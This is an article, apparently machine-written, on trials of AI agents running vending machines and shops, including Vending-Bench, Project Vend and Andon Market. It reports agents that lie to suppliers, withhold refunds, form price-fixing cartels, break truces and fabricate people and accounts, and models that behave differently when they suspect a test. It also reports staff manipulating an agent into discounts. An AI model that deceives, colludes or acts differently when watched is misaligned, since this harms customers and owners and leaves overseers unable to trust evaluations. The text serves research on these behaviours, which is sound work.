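# Field trials of AI agents running commerce on an owner's behalf

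## What it means for an agent to run a shop faithfully

Since early 2025, researchers have been testing how language models run small businesses and handle their money. In the best-known trial, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems, to have Claude run a snack shop in Anthropic's office. Later trials put models in charge of a street shop, a café, a newsroom's snack cabinet and lists of things that office workers wanted to sell. In each trial the model is an *agent*, meaning that it acts over many steps through tools such as email, web search or a checkout system. Its *owner*, or "principal" in economics, is the person or firm whose money and goods it handles. The trials are interesting mainly because they can show whether the agent serves its owner when nobody has scripted the customers, the sellers or the events.

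### From language model to shopkeeper

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early simulated test of shopkeeping, describes the simplest way to turn one into an agent, which is to run it in a loop. On each pass, a program gives the model its task and the record of events so far. The model responds with a tool call, such as a search query or an email. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the record and starts again.

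The task itself sits in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before it starts work. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company's account of its first office shop, prints part of the one it used. The prompt tells the model that it owns a vending machine and that its task is to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". Most of the rest is practical: the starting balance, the addresses, how many products fit in a slot, the fact that a balance below zero means bankruptcy, and the hourly fee that Andon Labs charges for physical work. (The prompt casts the model as the owner. The money and the stock of course belonged to the people running the trial.)

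The agent in that shop could search the web, send and receive email, change prices at the checkout, and use Slack, a workplace chat app, where customers could write to it. It also kept notes, because the full history of the shop would have overflowed the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Backlund and Petersson likewise passed their models only the last 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gave them a scratchpad and two kinds of database to write in. Notes are a poor substitute for memory, because the agent has to write down the right thing and later think to look it up. If it promises a price on Monday and doesn't write it down, it may have no record of the promise by Friday.

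A model's *scaffolding* is everything built around it to let it do a job, including its prompts, tools, notes and procedures. A trial always tests a model and its scaffolding together.

Suppose an employee asks the shop on Slack for a case of ginger beer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's second phase in enough detail to trace what would happen next. The message enters the record, and the model reads it on its next pass. Its instructions require it to check the price and delivery time before it answers, so it compares suppliers in a web browser and finds the case for $24 including shipping. It offers the case at $36. The *margin*, the share of the selling price left after the cost of the item, is then one third. The customer may accept, haggle, plead or cite a company policy that entitles staff to a lower price. If the agent gives way, it makes a *concession*, meaning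 a discount, refund, credit or free item at its owner's expense.

Once the agent and the customer agree, the agent creates a payment link to collect the money before ordering anything. It cannot place the order alone, because Anthropic withheld the means of payment so that it would have to check with a human before each purchase. A person buys the ginger beer and somebody puts it in the fridge. The agent then updates its inventory and writes back to the customer.

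People do the hands-on work in all the physical shops. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reports. Because humans check purchases, a ruinous sale that an agent agrees to may never be carried out, so the amount the agent promised can differ from the amount the owner lost.

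### Fidelity, and why profit does not measure it

An agent's *fidelity* is the degree to which its actions serve the interests and instructions of its owner rather than those of customers, sellers or anyone else. An agent that gives the owner's goods to a stranger because of a forged order has failed in fidelity, even if it shows no sign of favouring the forger.

An agent can be faithful to the owner and still be generous to customers. A shopkeeper who replaces a burst can of soda for free is probably doing what the owner would want, since a shop that refuses every refund will lose customers. Instructions also leave a lot out. An owner who asks for profits, for example, assumes the shop will obey the law. In office trials, the customers are often the owner's staff, so a free bag of chips for an Anthropic employee is a loss to the shop but perhaps a cheap perk for Anthropic. The system prompt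 names profit as the task, though, so it seems fair to hold the agent to that.

A shop run by an agent can lose money for three reasons. The agent may be unable to do the job, so that it forgets an order, misreads a delivery date, or quotes a price without finding out what the item costs. It may be able to do the job but yield to someone else's wishes, as when it knows the cost and the goal but sells below cost because a customer asked. Or the market may be so bad that no shopkeeper could have made money in it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on the company's vending machines in various offices, similarly distinguishes an agent's capabilities, meaning how well it performs the task, from its misbehaviour. Misbehaviour in the report is broader than yielding to customers and also includes deception and power-seeking.

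An agent that sells an item for less than it cost could have done so through inability or by yielding to pressure, and telling which requires knowing what information it had. For the second phase of its office shop, Anthropic changed the inventory system so that the agent could always see what it had paid for each item. After that change, ignorance of the cost is a weak explanation for a sale at a loss. Another test is to rerun the same sale with nobody pressing for a discount. If the mistake disappears, the pressure probably caused it. This test is easy to run in a simulation but nearly impossible in a working shop.

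Profit depends on both the agent's conduct and events outside its control. In one invented shop, the agent buys 300 snacks at $1 each and sells 100 of them at $2 before the firm upstairs opens a free canteen. Sales collapse, so the agent stops ordering, sells 80 more at 50 cents before the stock expires, and throws out the rest. It has taken in $240 on an outlay of $300, a loss of $60, but it did what a sensible owner would have done. In a second invented shop, a heatwave raises demand for cold drinks. The agent buys 500 cans at $1 and lists them at $3, which every buyer would have paid, but it drops the price to $2 for the 200 people who complain. The shop sells every can and makes $800, $200 less than a loyal agent would have made.

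The bookkeeping fits in a line:

P = M − C − Y

Here P is the actual profit, M is what a competent and loyal shopkeeper would have made in the same market, C is the loss from inability and Y is the loss from yielding. In the canteen shop M is −$60, and C and Y are both zero, so P is −$60. In the heatwave shop M is $1,000, C is zero and Y is $200, so P is $800. An owner who compared only the two values of P would dismiss the canteen agent, even though it was the loyal one. Comparing the discounts would also mislead the owner, because the loyal agent sold below cost and the disloyal one never did.

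Real cases are messier because blunders and concessions can lead to one another, and researchers can estimate M but not observe it directly. Backlund and Petersson had one person do their simulated task for five hours as a baseline, though one person is a weak basis for comparison. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent simulated test of vending businesses, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It lists efforts to learn more, including a method that attributes gains and losses to particular actions. For fidelity, the most useful evidence is often the message log, which shows who asked for what and how the agent replied.

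### What a field trial adds to a simulation

In a *simulation*, software plays the customers, suppliers or competitors, while in a *field trial* the agent deals with real people whose behaviour is unscripted.

Vending-Bench simulates its customers with an equation. For each product, a language model supplies a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which sets how steeply sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. These customers can only buy or not buy. They can't send the agent a hard-luck story, so a good score is almost no evidence of whether the agent would give in to one. Other simulations let outside parties try to influence the agent. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which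 three models ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Even in that test, the designers decided who could write to the agent and through what channel.

Real customers think of things that designers don't. Anthropic gives this as a reason for opening a shop, saying that simulations "only get you so far". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, goes further in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, saying that models "behave very differently in real life compared to in simulation". His company runs such trials for a living, and his remark is an observation without a measured comparison behind it. The claim is plausible, though. The first office shop stayed open for about a month, long enough for customers to come back, remember what had worked and tell their colleagues. A Vending-Bench run is usually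 over in five to ten hours, however many days it simulates.

The other difference is that an agent's bad decisions in a real shop cost the owner money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners of Andon Market gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease. Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm, where, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), an agent running on Google's Gemini does nearly everything except make and serve the coffee.

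In exchange, researchers give up a good deal of control. Anthropic kept changing its shop's models, tools and instructions while the shop was open, and it acknowledges that there is no clean break between the two phases. If profits rise in such a shop, it is hard to say which change caused the increase. Backlund and Petersson could run every model five times from the same starting point, but researchers can't restart an office shop under the same conditions or test a different agent on identical customers.

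Field trials are also less natural than they sound. In Anthropic's first shop, the email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent knowing. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, in an account of the newsroom trial republished by To Vima, describes a cabinet with no locks or sensors that ran on the honour system, so the agent knew only what Stern logged and what people told it. Many customers at AI companies also enjoy *red teaming*, which means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Andon Labs welcomes this as free safety testing but concedes that it may make the trials less realistic. Resisting such customers is a hard test, and an agent that fails it might still have served ordinary customers well.

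Some designs provide part of the experimental control that a trial with a single shop lacks. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded colleagues' real belongings. Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the answers shaped a system prompt for that person's agent. The agents then traded in four parallel markets without asking anyone's approval. In two of the markets, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, which provides a proper comparison group, though people exchanged goods in only one of the four. The agents traded only with other agents, so no human could try to persuade them during a trade. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is entirely simulated. Its buying and selling agents search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay in a market built from synthetic data, which the researchers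 chose so that they could control and repeat their experiments.

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is an attempt at repeated runs with real customers, in which models think up online businesses and run them for profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the terms were three models, five businesses each, $1,000 of starting capital per business and no human help. Because every business is a different idea, each model's five businesses are not quite five repeats of one experiment.

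The table lists the main trials in rough order of date.

| Trial and date | Setting | Model or agent | Counterparts | Real money and goods? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, February 2025 | Simulated vending machine | Nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini | Software customers; suppliers with AI-written emails | No | Backlund and Petersson |
| Project Vend, first phase, spring 2025 | Anthropic's San Francisco office | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff; Andon Labs as wholesaler | Yes | Anthropic |
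| Andon Labs' office machines, to August 2025 | Seven machines at AI and related companies | Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | More than 500 users | Yes | Andon Labs |
| Project Vend, second phase, 2025 | Anthropic offices in San Francisco, New York and London | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Anthropic staff | Yes | Anthropic |
| Magentic Marketplace, October 2025 | Simulated market for restaurants and contractors | Several frontier models | Other agents | No | Bansal and colleagues |
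| Wall Street Journal trial, November–December 2025 | Newsroom | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5 | Nearly 70 journalists | Yes | To Vima |
| Project Deal, December 2025 | Classified market in Anthropic's San Francisco office | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Colleagues' agents | In one market of four | Anthropic |
| Andon Market, from April 2026 | Street shop in San Francisco | Luna | The public, suppliers and hired staff | Yes | KTVU |
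| Andon Café, from April 2026 | Café in Stockholm | Mona, on Google's Gemini | The public and hired baristas | Yes | Daily Sabah |
| Competing vending machines, August 2026 | Simulated street in San Francisco | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | Rival agents | No | Vending Times |
| Make Me a Million-Bench, November–December 2026 | Fifteen online businesses | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | The public, online | Yes | Faisal |

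## Simulated vending businesses

The office shops grew out of a simulation called Vending-Bench. Backlund and Petersson built it in early 2025 to find out whether a language model could keep ordering drinks, filling a machine and setting prices for months. Each of these tasks is simple on its own.

### The original test

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. To get stock, it searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. If the address exists in the real world, the program looks up the firm and has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a plausible reply. Once the agent sends a proper order, the goods arrive in storage a few days later. A second model, the sub-agent, follows the agent's instructions to do the on-site work of filling the machine, collecting cash and changing prices. Each tool call advances the clock by five minutes to five hours.

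The demand equation lowers sales when the agent charges more than an item's reference price, and the drop can be large enough to reduce profit. Suppose a can has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5 (the numbers are invented). If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20% above the reference price, sales fall by 30% to 7 cans. With a wholesale cost of $1 a can, the day's profit falls from $10 to $9.80.

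A run lasts 2,000 messages, or less if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end:

net worth = cash in hand + cash in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, finishing with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini came second with $906.86. The one human who tried the task finished with $844.05. The other seven models averaged less than $600, and four of them ended with less than the $500 they started with. But the human's five hours covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's runs averaged more than 100. By a rough calculation, the human made about $5 per simulated day and o3-mini about $4.

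Results varied so widely between runs of the same model that an owner could not have relied on the average to predict how one agent would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to increase its net worth in two of its five runs, and in the worst it finished with $476, which is the starting balance less twelve daily fees. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $571.85 because one run went well, while the other four failed within days without selling anything.

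### How runs collapsed

Most collapses began when the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent sent its sub-agent to stock the goods that morning. The goods often came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent treated the error as a crisis instead of trying again in the afternoon, as a person would have.

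In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage only once, before its order had arrived, and then sent its supplier a series of legal threats, including a demand for $30,926.50 within one second. An o3-mini agent started writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. A few agents recovered, including one running on Gemini 2.0 Flash that wrote hundreds of despairing messages before working out from the date on an email that its goods had arrived.

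Backlund and Petersson found that the collapses did not come when the 30,000-token window filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window was full by day 51 on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse. The timing counts against the idea that an agent works well until its window fills and then breaks, though nine averages are not much data. Forgetting could still do gradual harm, because an agent with a full window keeps losing old information.

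### Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena

The first version soon became too easy for the models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version based on what the company learned from its real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

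A run now covers a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs also simplified the score to the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock doesn't count. It tells the agent in the system prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

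In late September 2026 the leaderboard listed 63 models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,514.70, compared with $11,181.87 for Claude Opus 5. A day later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol in second place with $14,428. A year of simulated trading cost $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484.21, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628.48.

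All these scores come from Andon Labs' own runs. Epoch AI tracks them on its *Vending-Bench 2* page, but takes its numbers from the same leaderboard. Small gaps between models mean little, since Opus 5's lead over several models falls within the margin on its average, about $2,100 either way. Even the leaders score well below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs once calculated a good strategy could make in the year.

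The design is a good measure of competence over a long stretch. Every model gets the same $500, the same rules and several attempts, so a gap as large as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 very probably comes from the models themselves. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. *AutoVend* describes similar tests that other researchers have since built around a supermarket and around groups of online stores.

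### Misconduct in pursuit of profit

As the models became better at the job, Andon Labs began to find misconduct in their logs. The first widely reported case involved Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. According to Claude World's summary of the findings, the agent withheld refunds from customers and listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from that firm, although it had been ordering from competitors. The supplier cut its prices by 40%.

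In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. Inc. quotes the email in which the model proposed to a rival that they all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and kept the cheaper ones to itself. Futurism reports that it denied this months later in simulated time. It also sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals that had run short.

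Later models repeated much of this. Lying to suppliers became so common that Andon Labs needed a rule for telling a lie from a mistake. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that rule, Claude Opus 5.5 clearly lied. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had just refused, and the new supplier matched it.

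The agents also treated customers poorly. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests and recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

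Collusion varied more from model to model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to fix prices, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5's reasoning is more informative than these counts. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

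The July 2026 simulation of a street with three rival models produced the most elaborate scheming. Сизов reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report Sol to the simulated head office, on the grounds that undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to head office and asked for a fine or a disqualification. Head office sent its standard reply that it might or might not act, and took no action.

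Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It still finished second, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400, according to TechFeed. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* attributes Opus 5's record $11,182 to lies and broken deals, but the model earned that sum in solo runs, where it had no rivals to make deals with.

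The table compares what the models earned alone with how they behaved in Andon Labs' solo and Arena runs.

| Model | Average balance, solo runs | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes; proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
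| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Withheld refunds; lied to suppliers; organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; never accepted collusion |

A high score doesn't require dishonesty, since GPT-6 Astra beat every other model here without lying. But an individual lie can still get a better deal, as when the supplier matched a price that Opus 5.5 had invented. Honesty doesn't guarantee competence either. Andon Labs' report *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that the model showed none of its predecessors' deception or power-seeking, but made much less money and fell for scam suppliers. Anthropic also acknowledged the model's weakness against adversarial agents in its system card, the safety report published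 with the model.

Developers pay attention to these tests. Andon Labs was the only outside evaluator to get its own section in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Latent Space's *Reality*. But the two companies' findings can look very different. Days before the reports of Opus 5's cartels, Anthropic announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, TechFeed notes. The findings could both be right, since a model may deceive rarely across a broad set of tests but often in a year-long contest that rewards only money.

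### Whether this is fidelity

These agents were arguably loyal. They pursued the one goal their prompt named, and every dollar they got out of a supplier went to the owner. Human buyers also bluff about rival offers, and many employers would be pleased with the results. In some runs, the prompt told the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. An agent that lies in a game about profit may also be doing what a good Diplomacy player does, and people don't take betrayal in that game as proof of bad character.

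An owner has interests beyond the final balance. In the United States, the Sherman Act makes price-fixing a crime, and a firm can't escape liability by pointing to an instruction to make money. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Act but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. A loyal manager who saw that risk would have raised it with the owner or left the deal alone. The unresponsive head office is a partial excuse, since an agent that gets no answers has little reason to keep reporting.

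The acts also differ in how much risk they create for the owner. Bluffing a supplier mostly risks the owner's reputation. Refusing an owed refund can bring a legal claim and drive customers away. Forming a cartel could bring a prosecution. The broken truces are perhaps the least harmful to anyone outside the game, despite sounding the most treacherous, because undercutting a cartel lowers prices for customers.

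The simulation penalizes almost none of this behavior. Andon Labs does not list the shop's reputation among the factors that drive sales, so an angry customer probably does not hurt the agent's later results. In the formula P = M − C − Y, where M is what a competent and loyal shopkeeper would have made, an agent that keeps $300 in refunds it owes can push P above M, because its score rises by $300 and the liability is not recorded. These agents followed the owner's stated instruction, but in a real shop the worst of them would probably have damaged the owner's interests.

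### Agents that suspect a test

These findings assume that the agents would act the same way in a real shop, but many of them have worked out that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If that is why it refused to pay, the log is weak evidence of how the model would treat a person with a real complaint. However, Andon Labs also reports that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the company tried to induce it. A model that simply regarded the simulation as a game would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the offences that are easiest to detect.

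Fable 5.2 recalled the terms of the demand equation from the published paper, 新智元 reports. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and that customers' complaints were part of a test. This was partly right, since Andon Labs does script bankrupt suppliers and demands for refunds. The agent placed only small orders, which didn't earn wholesale discounts, and paid about 40% more than it needed to. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor score to this caution, but it means that an agent's suspicion of being tested somewhat distorts even the measure of competence.

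Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment in which models could cheat on a task. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested affected a real choice in 43% of transcripts. But the company gives almost no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour, an omission that cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

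So a simulated shop could exaggerate an agent's misconduct if the agent thinks nobody can get hurt, or conceal it if the agent thinks its behavior is being evaluated. Running Vending-Bench with and without a line like peralice's would help show which effect is larger. It would not show how an agent handles real customers, who talked the agent running Anthropic's first office shop into losing money.

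## Project Vend, first phase: one agent runs an office shop

Anthropic's first shop was a small fridge in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office, with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth runs from March 13 to April 17, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

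### A snack shop that took special orders

Backlund and Petersson wanted to try their simulated business in real life, but they expected people to vandalize a machine in a public place. They pitched the idea to Anthropic, already a customer of Andon Labs, and Anthropic gave them the space. They told Latent Space that the first version took about three days to build because they reused the Vending-Bench code and replaced only the simulated parts.

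They pictured an agent that would study which snacks sold, reorder those and try out new ones. They hadn't planned for custom orders. But the agent's instructions allowed it to sell more unusual things, and any employee could write to it on Slack, so requests for odd items soon came in. Petersson had hoped that it would treat a request as an entrepreneur might, and perhaps stock the item once five other people had asked for it. Mostly it just got the item, as an assistant would.

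The part of the system prompt that Anthropic published sets profit as the agent's task and bars it from ordering far more than it can store, which is about 30 of each product. It also lets the agent ask Andon Labs staff questions for free. The published part has no rule about discounts or minimum prices and no mention that nearly all the customers would work for Anthropic.

The customers, goods and money were real, but the supply side was partly staged. The agent had no real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler. *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, describes routing the agent's messages through Andon Labs as a precaution. The agent's instructions also described its channel to customers as email, but it was actually Slack. PYMNTS reports that Petersson and Backlund carried in the stock themselves. The trial is therefore much better evidence of how the agent treated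 customers than of how it would bargain with suppliers, to whom later models often lied in simulation.

### How the shop lost money

The shop started with $1,000. According to AI Weirdness' *When a chatbot runs your store*, Anthropic's chart then shows a steady fall to $850, a slow recovery to $900 and a sharp drop to $750. TIME magazine puts the final figure at just under $800. Lewis-Kraus reports that a cheap sale of tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. A 17% fall from $900 leaves about $747, so that day probably accounts for more than half of the month's loss.

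One employee jokingly asked the shop for a cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that even a small piece feels absurdly heavy, and colleagues copied the request. The agent, which came to call such products "specialty metal items", ordered around 40 cubes, quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold most of them at a loss. If the one-day drop of about $150 covers all 40, the average loss was about $4 a cube. Buyers would probably have paid a few dollars more for the joke, and Anthropic describes such items as potentially high-margin.

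Staff also found that they could talk the agent into discounts. Kevin Troy, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the project, told TIME that appeals to fairness, such as complaining that a colleague had a discount code and the customer didn't, often succeeded. The agent let many people apply discounts to prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Lewis-Kraus adds that employees made up their own codes, and that one of them got 100% off.

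Lowering a quoted price is especially risky with special orders, because the agent may have already bought the item. If the customer then backs out, the shop is left with something few other people want. A human trader would ask for payment before buying the item, as the agent could in the second phase.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, describes another trick in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. One of his colleagues got $200 out of the agent by claiming that it had already promised a discount. An agent with patchy notes is easy to fool this way. Graham doesn't say when this happened, but if it was in the first month, the lie cost about as much as TIME's figure for the shop's whole loss.

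Other mistakes benefited nobody. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have earned $85, more than a third of the month's loss. The reply sounds like the entrepreneurial caution that Petersson had wanted, but the agent should have accepted this offer at once. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that employees could get it free from a fridge next to the shop.

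Anthropic reports that for a time the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented on Venmo, a payment app. Lewis-Kraus instead writes that the agent paid money into the invented account. Anthropic's version is probably more reliable, because it comes from the people who ran the trial.

In the formula P = M − C − Y, the Irn-Bru and the invented account belong to C, the loss from inability, because nobody had pressed the agent to turn down $85 or misdirect payments. The discounts and free items look like Y, the loss from yielding. The cubes are harder to classify because the agent didn't know what they cost but could have found out. It had already used web search to find two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk when somebody asked for it. In its later account of the second phase, Anthropic describes the earlier agent as "blurting out a low price". This suggests that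 the agent was so quick to satisfy the customer that it skipped a check it could have made.

### A discount for 99% of the customers

The agent offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One employee questioned the wisdom of this, given that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees".

Suppose the shop pays $2.00 for an item and lists it at $2.50 (the prices are invented). At the full price it makes 50 cents, a margin of 20%. An employee pays

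$2.50 × (1 − 0.25) = $1.875

and the shop loses 12.5 cents. Any discount larger than the margin has this effect, and selling more only adds to the loss. If 99 of every 100 buyers are employees, 100 sales bring in $188.13 on goods that cost $200.

A staff discount can make sense in a shop where most customers are outsiders who pay full price. At these prices the shop would break even if employees were 80% of its customers, but they were 99%, so almost nobody was paying full price to cover the discount. The agent could have kept the discount without losing money by raising the list price to $2.67 or more, but employees would then have paid at least $2.00, which is at most 50 cents below the old list price.

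The agent replied, "You make an excellent point!", and said that having so many customers from one company brought opportunities and challenges. After more discussion it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

This is the trial's best evidence on fidelity, because the agent can't have been unaware of the problem. An employee had explained it, and the agent had accepted the argument and announced a sensible policy. The agent may then have given in when customers asked again, or it may have lost track of its own decision, since Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in this phase. The message log could settle which happened if it recorded whether the agent looked at a note about the new policy before issuing the next code, but Anthropic's account isn't that detailed.

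The agent's change of policy may also have been a concession. It agreed with an employee who thought the discounts were foolish, and a few days later it agreed with employees who wanted them. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes. An agent like that will readily adopt a policy a customer proposes, whether the policy is good or bad.

### What the agent refused

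The agent did some parts of the job well. It kept track of its stock and reordered when items ran low. When an employee suggested that it take pre-orders for special items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. That was a sound idea in principle, because a shop that sells to order is less likely to end up with stock that nobody wants. (Lewis-Kraus first visited in May, after the period on Anthropic's chart, and found a moldering bag of potatoes among the chilled goods.)

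The agent also refused harmful requests. Anthropic's employees tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, and asked for methamphetamine, medieval weapons and instructions for making harmful substances. Anthropic had added no special defences against such attempts, so the refusals presumably came from the model's ordinary training.

The discounts can't be explained by an inability to say no, because the model refused requests for drugs and weapons from the same group of people who talked it into giving away chips. It seems to have had a better sense of which sales would be harmful than of which would be bad for the shop. The refusals did serve the owner, since selling a drug in the office would have caused Anthropic far more trouble than losing $200. But an owner learns very little about whether an agent will hold to its prices from seeing it refuse to sell drugs.

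### March 31 and April 1

On the afternoon of March 31, about two and a half weeks after the chart begins, the agent invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. According to Lewis-Kraus, it also said it had phoned the company's main office, and Backlund replied that Andon Labs didn't have one.

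The next morning the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and in response it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it realized that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that, the agent went back to normal work.

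Anthropic does not know what caused this, and Graham still had no explanation when CBS News asked months later. Nobody gained from the episode, so it is a failure of reliability and is little evidence about loyalty. The timing is still worrying for an owner, because a two-week trial would have ended before any of it happened. The recovery is not very reassuring either, because the agent got back to work by relying on a false explanation it had written in its own notes, where a false entry can mislead it long after the original confusion has passed. It had also threatened to replace the firm that restocked its fridge, over a conversation that never took place.

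### Whose shop it was

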